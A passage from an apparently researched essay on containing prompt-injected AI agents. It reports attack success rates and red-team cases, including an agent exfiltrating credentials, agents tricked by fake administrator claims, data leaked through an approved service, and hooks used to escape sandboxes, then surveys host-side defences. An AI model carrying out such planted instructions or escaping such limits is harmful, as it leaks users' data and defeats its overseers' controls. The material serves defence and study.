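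Surviving an automated attack doesn't prove safety either. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

### How far success rates have fallen

The best recent models resist planted instructions fairly well without any added defence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested agents on 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, taken from AgentDojo. GPT-5 wrote the planted texts and revised them over several rounds based on how the target agent responded. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, carried out the attacker's action in about 45% of runs. When GPT-5 was the target, it did so in 4.5%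 of runs if the text was written for one task, and in 4.7% if one text had to work for many tasks.

GPT-5 mostly ignored texts that claimed authority or announced an override. It often asked the user for more details instead of acting, which defeated attacks that relied on the agent working alone. The texts that worked looked like part of the job, such as payment details on a bill or a step supposedly required before a calendar would accept changes. They resemble the error messages that recommend a remedy, which a repair agent cannot simply ignore.

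How often an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker. When the researchers had the weaker GPT-5-mini write the all-purpose texts, GPT-5 followed them in 0.4% of runs instead of 4.7%. Attacks on an unchanged model could therefore succeed more often as better attacking models appear.

Attacks worked much less often when attackers could not practise on the target model. Hofer and colleagues tuned strings of mostly meaningless words on Qwen3-4B, then tried them on other companies' models. The strings worked in less than 2% of runs on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who doesn't know which model the web shop uses, but a smaller one for an attacker who does, because they can buy access to that model and practise on it.

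Anthropic reports lower attack success rates for its model Claude Opus 4.7. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers who could adapt succeeded in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the benchmark differs from AgentDojo, so they do not show that Opus 4.7 is safer than GPT-5.

Still, models have improved a lot since 2024. Llama 3.3 ran LogJack's planted commands in 86% of trials. Today, a stranger who leaves one crude instruction in the shop's log will almost certainly fail if the owner uses one of the most resistant models. But models that resist planted instructions are not equally resistant to false data, as Choi and colleagues found with their forged records.

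### What repeated attempts add up to

A low success rate can still give an attacker good odds over many attempts. AWS's *Agentic security* warns that the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

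If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When the success rate is low, cutting it to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once. How much this protects the shop depends on how easily the attacker can make more attempts. The stranger can add hundreds of lines to the log within minutes, but the agent reads them only when the owner asks it to check the log. An attacker who doesn't mind which shop they break into can make one attempt at each of a thousand shops.

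The formula can overstate the danger because real attempts are not independent. Suppose 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do. An attacker who repeats one wording a hundred times then has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that the formula gives. Some of GPT-4o's results in LogJack came close to this pattern.

Hofer's figures show the same effect across tasks. Each of the 80 pairs went through 24 trials, six for each of four planted texts. If the trials had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, about two-thirds of the pairs would have had at least one success. The actual share was 30% for the all-purpose texts and about 14% for the tailored ones. A minority of the pairs accounted for all the successes, and more attempts at the others might also have failed. On a real server, the owner might also notice a failed attempt and block the sender.

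The formula understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against Spotlighting from about 1% to over 95%. NVIDIA's testers described "frog-boiling", in which a series of harmless requests makes a later, harmful one seem normal to the agent. Some agents help attackers learn, as the GitHub assistant did with its public comments. Once an attacker finds wording that works reliably on a popular model, they can use it against everyone who runs that model.

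We can't tell from Anthropic's two figures which effect was stronger. At exactly 0.1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed 9.5% of the time, more than the reported 5–6%. But 0.1% is rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give 5% to 14%.

Even a small chance that an agent will carry out an attacker's request limits what security engineers can promise. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast the model with a processor feature that prevents stored data from running as code, which engineers can rely on because it works every time. A model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures. Nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a policy.

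### Requests the model has no chance to refuse

Even a perfectly resistant model would not prevent every substitution. A malicious router can replace a command after the model has written it, and a stored call can change after the owner approves it. In either case, the host blocks the substituted command if it does not permit that command.

An attacker can also get the user to deliver the request. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. It looked like ordinary set-up instructions but included a step for Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs.

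The model's defences do little here because they rely on what the user wants, and the instruction came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have acted the same way. It concludes that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing message.

### The reference monitor

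Operating-system designers faced a similar problem half a century ago, when they had to run untrusted programs on machines that held valuable data. James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force set out the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. It must meet three conditions:

- Every attempt goes through the check.
- The programs under its control cannot alter it.
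- It is small and simple enough for someone to verify that it works correctly.

Li and colleagues graded defences for agents against these conditions. The table shows a selection.

| Defence | No way around it | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Spotlighting | No | No | No |
| Ranking of instructions | Partly | No | No |
| Training to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
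| Software that intercepts tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Software that tracks where data came from | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sandbox on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker's text can change the effect of a rule in the prompt because both are part of the same input. If the agent's account has no permission to read the customer table, a log entry may still persuade the model to try. The operating system will deny the attempt, because it checks only the account, the operation and the file.

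The grades rest on the researchers' reasoning about each design, and the sandbox's full marks seem generous. In practice, the researchers counted a defence as verifiable if someone could check its policy in advance. Anderson's condition also applies to the mechanism that enforces the policy, and a sandbox on an ordinary server usually depends on a large operating-system kernel that nobody has proved correct.

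Li and colleagues also warn that a check outside the model is reliable only if it covers every route to the resource. Their experiments on coding agents found routes that some checks missed. A second model acting as judge has a further weakness, because it reads text that the agent controls.

Agents have few such protections today. The same team compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, covering both functions and protections. They found no counterpart for 65 of them, most of which were protections.

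### Least privilege

A reference monitor would do little to protect the web shop, because the owner gave the agent administrator rights. The operating system would allow nearly everything the agent tried, including changes to the permissions themselves. The owner also needs to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 list of design principles for secure systems.

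The principle is easier to apply to a program with a fixed purpose. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs, and others can check the code to see whether it needs them. An agent gets its purpose from a sentence the user has just typed. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but have no other access to the user's GitLab account.

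If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change. The safest approach is to clear the agent's context and work out permissions from the new request, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If it keeps the context, the text of the issue may influence which permissions it gets. Christodorescu and colleagues propose writing permissions in languages precise enough for software to calculate how each added permission changes what the agent can do overall.

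Current advice often ties an agent's permissions to those of its user. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends this in guidance published with AWS. Under that guidance, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, an agent should not be able to open a record for a person who cannot open it through the normal application. This works well in a company where many employees share one agent.

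The shop's owner is allowed to do anything on the server, so the owner has to limit the agent's permissions to what the repair needs. The agent might be allowed to read the logs and restart the web server, but not to open the customer table or contact unknown addresses. AWS recommends temporary credentials with limited scope, so that access given for one repair does not remain afterwards. If the owner removes too many permissions, however, the agent may find the fault but be unable to fix it.

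### The current advice from industry

Security teams at several large companies now tell their customers to start with limits outside the model. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's response to a January 2026 NIST request for information, recommends a "security box" of fixed rules around the agent that determine which tools it can use, what it can do with them and which data it can reach. The guidance from SANS and AWS says that "the model is never the control." According to Help Net Security, the guidance treats refusing every tool call that no rule permits as the most important design pattern for securing agents.

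NVIDIA reached a similar view through its own tests. Its testers could often get an agent to comply by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging it. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its machine. They found that the newest models were harder to manipulate, but that an expert with enough time could still manipulate nearly all of them.

These recommendations are weaker evidence than their number suggests. AWS and NVIDIA both sell products that provide such limits. NVIDIA's post gives no success rates, and its testers could chat directly with most of the agents they tested, which the stranger attacking the web shop cannot do.

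Anthropic's statement carries more weight in one respect, since the company is describing the limits of its own models. It advises developers to contain the agent's environment first and shape the model's behaviour second. It divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do, which one can write as

expected loss = p · D

Better training has lowered the probability, p, that an agent takes a harmful action. But the damage such an action could cause, D, grows as agents become more capable and companies give them more access. The expected loss is p × D, so if p falls to a tenth while D grows tenfold, the loss stays the same. Limits on the host reduce D even if nobody knows p.

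AWS expects that specialised agents may one day replace some of the fixed enforcement rules, if experience shows that the agents make better decisions.

### Operations and purposes

The main objection to relying on the host is that it receives operations without their purposes. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in browser agents, which act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks makes little sense, because the same click can buy something on one page and close a window on another. Describing actions in terms closer to their purpose, such as "buy" instead of "click", makes them easier to compare with the user's request, but somebody still has to turn that request into rules.

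Supporters can reply that a limit doesn't need to recognise an attack to reduce the harm it causes. If the web shop's server can connect only to the sites it needs for updates and payments, the agent cannot send the customer table to an attacker's server, even if the attacker has deceived it. The rule would also block the owner's request to send the table somewhere new. That is a real drawback, but if exceptions depended on the agent's explanation, an attacker could try to get one by deceiving the agent.

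When NVIDIA's testers faced strict network rules on the host, they had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. They had to keep the agent cooperative, get past filters on its output and start again when it began to refuse. The model's resistance took more effort to overcome because the host had blocked the easier routes.

Despite the limits, attackers got some agents to reveal credentials in the chat, which the network rules did not cover. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork, its agent for office work. The network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs to run. Planted instructions got the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Anthropic has since closed this route, but the case shows that a host-side limit can work as designed and still let data out.

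Even with a limit that has no such gaps, the shop still depends largely on the model's judgement for permitted actions such as the database downgrade. Better training therefore remains worthwhile even when the limits are well chosen. Cutting the success rate of attacks from 5% to 0.1%, for example, would make any one attempt fifty times less likely to succeed.

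## How do isolation, permissions and network limits contain a substituted request?

An operating system can block a program when it tries to open a file, make a system call, connect to another machine or act with another account's rights. The administrator of the web shop's server can set limits on each of these actions before the agent starts work. The limits then stay the same whatever the agent reads in the log, and enforcing them on the host doesn't require knowing what the owner asked for.

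### Files and system calls

On Linux, a feature called Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files, as Salaün (2026) describes in *Landlock*. The harness lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading, writing and executing files. It names the folders in which it still permits each action, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, denies that action everywhere else. Every process that the restricted program starts inherits these rules and can add more but can't remove any.

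The kernel checks Landlock rules when a process opens a file, but not at each later read or write. Suppose an attacker plants a log line with an instruction to read the file that holds the database password. If the rules allow access only to the log folder, the agent's attempt fails and it receives an error. The result is the same whether the attempt comes from the agent's own command, a script or an installer. In Khan's test of the attack on Cline, Landlock rules on the agent's process would also have applied to the package installer that ran the harmful code.

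File rules do not cover data that a process gets through another program. An agent with a database password can query the customer table through the database server without opening any of the database's files, so the administrator also has to deny access in the database's permissions. A restricted process might likewise use a more privileged service on the same machine to act for it, making that service a confused deputy. Recent versions of Landlock can block connections to such services.

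Landlock cannot stop a process from changing a file's permissions or owner, although the ordinary account checks still apply. Its network rules specify a port but no address, so a rule that allows encrypted web traffic allows it to any server.

Another Linux feature, seccomp, has the kernel run a short filter each time a process makes a system call. The filter checks the call's number and arguments, and can allow the call, return an error or end the process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, these filters cannot follow pointers. When a program opens a file, the argument is only the memory address of the file's name, so seccomp cannot distinguish the error log from the password file. This restriction is deliberate, because if the filter read the name from memory, the program could change it between the check and the opening of the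 file, much as an attacker can change a stored tool call after the owner has approved it.

Filtering system calls reduces the number of kernel functions an attacker can reach, but according to the documentation it "isn't a sandbox". In the web shop, filtering helps if a planted command starts a program that exploits a flaw in a rarely used part of the kernel.

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, which can limit a program's access to files and the network. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the file system. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, package managers and test programs inherit the limits when Codex starts them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, gives this inheritance as the main reason to enforce limits in the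 operating system. A harness can inspect a command before it runs, but it can't control the programs that the command starts.

Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer but write only in the project's folder. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the administrator has turned on a setting that makes this an error.

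### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes their own file system and list of processes. If a planted command deletes every file it can find, it deletes the container's files but not the shop's. The processes still use the host's kernel, though, so a flaw in that kernel may let them escape the container.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. NVIDIA recommends this kind of separation, with either a full virtual machine or a lighter version that starts faster.

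Complete isolation would stop a repair agent from doing its job, because the broken shop is outside the isolated environment. OpenAI had a similar problem when it adapted Codex for Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the company rejected Microsoft's disposable virtual machine partly because Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's real tools.

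The administrator can instead share selected folders with the virtual machine. Anthropic's Cowork offers three kinds of sharing: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Anthropic warns that the software must follow links before it checks a path, because a link in a shared folder can point to a file outside that folder. In the web shop, sharing the logs as read-only would let the agent investigate the fault, but the agent would need another way to make the repair.

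### A separate account

When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the permissions of the account it runs under. This check stops very little if the agent runs as an administrator. If the agent has its own account without administrator rights, a planted command cannot remove the payment module or read another account's private files.

The administrator can then give back a few rights. The usual tool on Linux is sudo, which checks each request to run a command with higher rights against a list of permitted commands. The list should contain complete commands, such as the exact command that restarts the web server, because many programs can start others. However, a process without administrator rights can apply Landlock only if it first gives up the ability to gain rights through programs such as sudo. An agent under Landlock therefore needs a separate service for the privileged steps.

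OpenAI's work on Windows shows that network rules can also depend on which account runs the agent's commands. The first version of the Codex sandbox changed environment variables, settings that programs read when they start, so that common tools sent their traffic to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. Windows Firewall could block such connections, but it could not single out the agent's commands while they ran under the user's account. The team therefore created two extra accounts and blocked all outbound traffic from one of them.

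Within the sandbox, Windows allows a write only if both the account and a special sandbox identity have permission to write to the file. OpenAI lets that identity write to the project folder, but not to the subfolders that hold the project's history and the agent's settings. Because of the new accounts, installation now requires administrator rights, and OpenAI had to give the accounts permission to read many of the user's files.

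### Outbound connections

A deny-by-default network rule blocks every connection except those the administrator has listed. When a process tries to connect, a firewall compares the address, the port and sometimes the account with its rules. A proxy, a program that passes traffic on, can also check the name of the site. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy for Claude Code. It runs outside the sandbox, is the sandbox's only route to the network, and prompts the user about any site not on the list.

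In the web shop, this would keep the customer table from reaching the stranger's server and stop the agent from fetching an "update" from the stranger's address. It would also stop a planted program from contacting the stranger's machine for further commands.

Programs can also leak data through DNS, the system that turns site names into addresses, by looking up a name that contains the data. NVIDIA therefore advises letting the agent use only trusted DNS servers.

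Approving a site allows every action the agent can take there. Cowork could upload files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service because the proxy checked only the destination. Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which accepts a request to that service only if it carries the session's own token, so requests that use the attacker's key are now rejected.

Network rules and file rules depend on each other. A deceived agent can send out any file it can read if no network rules are in place. It may also be able to escape the sandbox and regain network access by altering certain files, unless file rules prevent it.

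### Credentials the agent cannot read

Developers commonly pass passwords and keys to a program through environment variables to keep them off disk. NVIDIA's testers found that this does not hide the secrets from an agent that can run commands, because the agent can print its own environment. They also found keys in command histories, configuration files and code repositories.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds a key and uses it for the agent. Claude Code on the web reaches GitHub in this way:

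1. The agent's copy of git, the program that manages versions of code, contacts the broker with a limited credential.
2. The broker checks the credential and the request, including whether the agent is changing only the branch that the user chose.
3. The broker attaches the real key and sends the request to GitHub.

If a log entry tells the web shop's agent to print the payment company's key, the agent has no key to print.

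The agent can still ask the broker to use a key, so the broker must also limit which operations it performs with that key. If the payment key can issue refunds, a deceived agent could obtain one unless the broker refuses the request. If a task requires the agent to hold a credential itself, NVIDIA recommends a short-lived one with narrow rights, which the administrator cancels when the task ends.

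### NVIDIA's list and the ban on writing configuration files

NVIDIA's testers combined these measures into a list for coding agents. They consider three controls mandatory and recommend six more. They based the list on their experience attacking agents and published no measurements of how much each control helps.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to approved places | Mandatory | Attackers could copy data out or take remote control |
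| Block writes outside the workspace, the folder where the agent works | Mandatory | Some files elsewhere run automatically, such as a shell's start-up file |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | These files can start programs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Attackers learn less about the machine |
| Sandbox the whole programming environment and everything it starts | Recommended | Add-ons and start-up scripts might otherwise run without limits |
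| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A flaw in the host's kernel could let an attacker out |
| Ask for approval every time the agent needs an exception | Recommended | One approval would otherwise cover later actions |
| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Recommended | The agent cannot reveal a secret it doesn't have |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old code and secrets would otherwise build up |

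The ban on changing configuration files applies even inside the workspace, where the agent may change everything else. A coding agent's settings can contain hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at certain events, such as when the user submits a prompt. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so an attacker who gets the agent to write one can have the harness run it without the sandbox's limits. Other settings list the commands that need no approval, and instruction files influence the agent in every later session. A harmful hook that the agent saves in a shared code repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

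NVIDIA advises that users edit these files by hand and that the agent be blocked from changing them, even with the user's approval. Three flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code, which outside researchers reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, support this advice. They let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, the attacker put a hook in the project's settings, and Claude Code ran it at start-up.

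The ban is harder to apply to the web shop, because a repair may require changing the web server's configuration file, which can also make the server load other programs. The administrator could let the agent propose a change and have someone else write it to the file.

### How containment differs between Anthropic's products

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products, partly because their users differ in how well they can judge a command.

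| Product | Where code runs | What the agent can reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session |
| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's machine | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, no network |
| Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's machine | Folders the user has shared |

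The chat service's containers use gVisor, software that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Because the code runs on Anthropic's servers, the company has to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another.

Claude Code at first asked for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. Adding a sandbox cut the requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within the sandbox's limits. However, a process outside the sandbox still decides which commands to run inside it, and persuasive text or a tired user can cause that process to run a command without those limits.

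Cowork's users often cannot read shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But when the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside, so that Claude could still help the user when the machine failed, and kept code execution inside. Local tool servers also moved outside, where Anthropic treats them like other software the user installs.

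In Anthropic's failures, standard components such as the hypervisor and gVisor held up, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself let data out. The company therefore advises other developers to prefer components that have already survived years of attacks.

### A closed list of commands

An isolated agent still needs a way to change the host. The administrator can give the agent a short list of operations instead of a shell, and have another program turn each operation the agent chooses into a command.

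Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built such a system for teams that respond to computer intrusions. A model reads security alerts, which may contain an attacker's text, and recommends a response:

1. A central server, the manager, groups related alerts into an incident and sends it to the model.
2. The model picks an intent from a closed list: block an internet address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script that the manager has prepared. It also supplies the argument, such as the address to block.
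3. The manager checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form.
4. The manager inserts the argument into a command that its developers wrote in advance for each operating system. It then checks that the program is on an approved list and that the text contains no characters with a special meaning for the shell.
5. A small program on the affected machine runs the command.

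Let I be the list of intents, V_i the arguments that the manager accepts for intent i, and T_i the prepared command. An attacker who fully controls the model can make the host run only commands from the set

A = {T_i(v) : i ∈ I, v ∈ V_i}

The administrator can inspect this set in advance and consider what its worst member would do, unless the agent has a general shell, which makes the set too large to inspect.

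The researchers tested the system with 54 alerts from three simulated intrusions, and the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases, it correctly proposed blocking an address used to guess passwords, including a case where the researchers had planted an instruction in the alert. One proposal to end a process named the wrong target, in a form that the manager would reject. In the remaining four, the model proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling a misused account.

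The system held all 41 actions for manual approval and executed none of them. The test therefore shows what the model proposed, but not how the system would perform on its own. The four mistaken choices were also in a valid format, so the manager's checks would have let them through. Those checks can confirm that an argument is an internet address, but not that it belongs to an attacker. If an attacker got the model to block the payment company's address, the web shop could lose its sales.

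Koutidis and colleagues also put a language-model filter in front of the model. It raised the detection rate on 200 attack samples from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The samples came from collections of jailbreak prompts, some with added disguises, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter detects false diagnoses that read like ordinary log text.

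A closed list also restricts legitimate work. This one is good for containing an intrusion, but it has no general command for installing a fix or restoring an earlier configuration. A repair agent would need a longer list, and each addition would give an attacker another option.

### Checking a tool against its code

So far the administrator has had to trust that each tool matches its description. A prototype from Brown University checks the tool's code against that description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file as described but also sends usage data to an outside server.

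The prototype starts with static analysis, which examines the tool's code without running it and considers every path the code could take. The analysis produces a synopsis, a short list of the tool's possible effects, such as writing files or using the network. When the agent tries to call the tool, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with a policy. If the policy forbids network use and the synopsis includes it, the software rejects the call before the tool runs.

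This can be too strict, because the analysis may show that a tool writes files but not which ones. The tool's developer wraps each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual file name when the tool writes. The user's software sends the sandbox's rules with each call. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every such operation and that no code in the tool can alter the rules.

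The researchers tried the prototype on a tool server with three tasks, each in a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers also assumed that a suitable policy for each request already existed. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, a language that makes this kind of analysis easier, but many agent tools use Python or JavaScript. The analysis cannot trace what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services. A full system would also need proof that the server runs the code that the analysis examined.

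With such proof, this approach could help with tools that change while keeping their names. If an update to the web shop's log reader added a hidden network connection, the new synopsis would list it. But if the update only made the tool return false log entries, the list of effects might not change.

### A policy for the web shop

The following example policy combines these controls for the shop's repair agent, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The agent and its harness run in a virtual machine under an ordinary account. A manager on the host carries out repairs and can perform only a fixed list of operations. A broker adds the key to requests and passes them to the model provider.

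| | The agent gets | The agent does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Logs and the shop's program code, read-only; configuration files with passwords removed, read-only; one scratch folder for writing | Database files, backups, keys, start-up files, the harness's settings |
| Services | Requests to the manager to restart the web server or database, restore the last configuration the owner marked as good, or update an installed package from its official source | A shell on the host; control of accounts, backups or the firewall |
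| Database | An account that can read the version, error counts and table structure | The contents of the customer table |
| Addresses | The manager and the broker | Every other address, including outside DNS servers |
| Credentials | A token for the manager and broker that expires after the repair | The keys for the model provider, the database administrator and the payment company |

The owner can approve anything else one action at a time, but a few actions stay blocked even with approval, such as giving the agent access to the customer table or the harness's settings. NVIDIA recommends a similar arrangement in tiers. A new package, a downgrade or a new configuration would need approval, and the owner would see the exact change on a separate device. The agent therefore couldn't install the missing image library from the earlier example until the owner was available to approve it.

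The policy would have these effects on substituted requests:

| Substituted request | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the customer table to an outside address | The database refuses the query, and the network rules block the address |
| Run a planted command | It runs in the virtual machine, where it can damage the scratch folder and interrupt the repair |
| Install an "update" from the stranger's address | The manager's update command has no place for an address |
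| Add a hook to the harness's settings | The attempt to write the file fails |
| Remove the working payment module | The manager has no such operation, so the agent must ask the owner |
| Restart the web server again and again | The manager allows it until a limit on restarts applies |
| Restore the last good configuration without need | The manager does it, which may undo a recent correction |
| Downgrade the database because of a false diagnosis | The owner decides |

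A malicious router that rewrites the agent's tool calls would face the same limits, but it could also read the log text sent to the model, which may include customers' names and addresses. The administrator could reduce this risk by connecting the broker directly to the provider and replacing visitors' text with labels, as AIOpsShield does.

The agent's report to the owner remains open to attack because the agent needs to explain what it found. A planted line could influence that explanation or add a link to a harmful page. The owner could still approve the downgrade after reading a convincing report that the last database update caused the problem.

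## Can the host tell whether an action belongs to the user's request?

Under the example policy, the manager restores the shop's last good configuration whenever the agent requests it, even if the repair doesn't need it and the agent was misled by a log line that a stranger wrote. A fixed list must include every operation that some repair may need, so an attacker can exploit those operations.

Shortening the list of permitted actions blocks too much ordinary work. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a programming agent with one strict set of permissions for every task. None of the 340 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its ordinary tasks, mainly because it could not save changes to the code. When the permissions could vary with the task, it solved 73%.

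Researchers have therefore tried to fit the limits to each task, or to check where an action's details came from. Three systems began this work. CaMeL tracks the origin of each value in a program written from the user's request. Progent checks tool calls against rules that a model can draft from the task. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and checks the labels as the agent works. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), who propose a rival design in *Agent-Sentry*, consider all three too rigid. They point to a test in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks, which required agents to discover what to do along the way.

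### A policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a Google prototype in which a model writes a new policy for every request:

1. The policy model receives the request, descriptions of the tools and any information the developer trusts, such as file names and users' email addresses. It does not receive the contents of files or emails.
2. It writes rules for each tool. A rule states whether the agent may use the tool at all and what pattern each argument must match. The model adds a reason that a person can check.
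3. Before each command, ordinary code compares the command with the rules. It either lets the command run or returns the reason for the refusal, and the agent can then try something else.

In one Conseca example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent emails from work. The policy forbids deleting emails and allows the agent to send them only from Alice's account, to work.com addresses, with "urgent" in the subject. The stated reason for the sending rule limits recipients to users on the work email list, but the rule's pattern accepts any work.com address. Conseca relies on experts to catch such mismatches.

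The attacker in this threat model can change only outside text, such as by sending Alice an email. Because the policy model never reads that text, the attacker cannot use it to loosen the rules. Trusting names carries a small risk because a long email address could itself contain an instruction.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks on a Linux machine, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model. On average, the agent finished 14 tasks without a policy, 12 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion. It finished none with a fixed policy that banned all changes.

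The researchers also planted an email with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The researchers do not give an attack success rate, and a single planted email could not establish one. They say writing a policy can take seconds, but they report no measured delay.

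For the web shop, the policy model would have to set the permissions before anyone has read the log. It would have to allow both a restart and a database downgrade, or risk blocking the right fix. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their policy model cannot predict actions that depend on data it has not seen.

### Separate permissions for each helper

Some coding agents divide their work among helpers. An orchestrator agent might send a "runner" to run the tests and a "patcher" to edit the code. If both helpers share one policy, it has to allow code edits for the patcher, so it also allows them for the runner. If the test output contains a planted instruction to replace a signing key, the runner can carry it out.

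Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give each helper its own permissions. Their harness, CapScope, works as follows:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the whole task needs. Ordinary code checks this prediction and freezes it as a ceiling, D.
2. When the orchestrator delegates work, it proposes a set of permissions C′ for the helper. CapScope may add permissions that the helper's role requires, and then removes everything outside the ceiling.
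3. Before each tool call, CapScope checks the permissions of the agent that made it.

A permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is reading, writing or running a command, and φ is a test on the arguments, such as "the file is in the folder src". The helper receives

Σ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ is no broader than some c ∈ D}

A call goes ahead only if Σ contains a permission for that kind of action and the arguments meet that permission's condition. CapScope checks each part of a compound command separately, so a helper with permission to run the tests cannot append another command. The GitHub assistant that the IBM team attacked had no such protection.

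The researchers call these permissions capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's because the model still names a file or command as text, and the harness looks up whether that agent may use it.

The threat model covers planted text in anything the agent reads from the project. The tests used five small Python projects, each with one bug, and an instruction hidden in one of five places. The instruction was to do something ordinary, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Each combination of project and place was run three times under each of four arrangements, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

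| Arrangement | Attacks carried out, of 75 | Repairs finished, of 75 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

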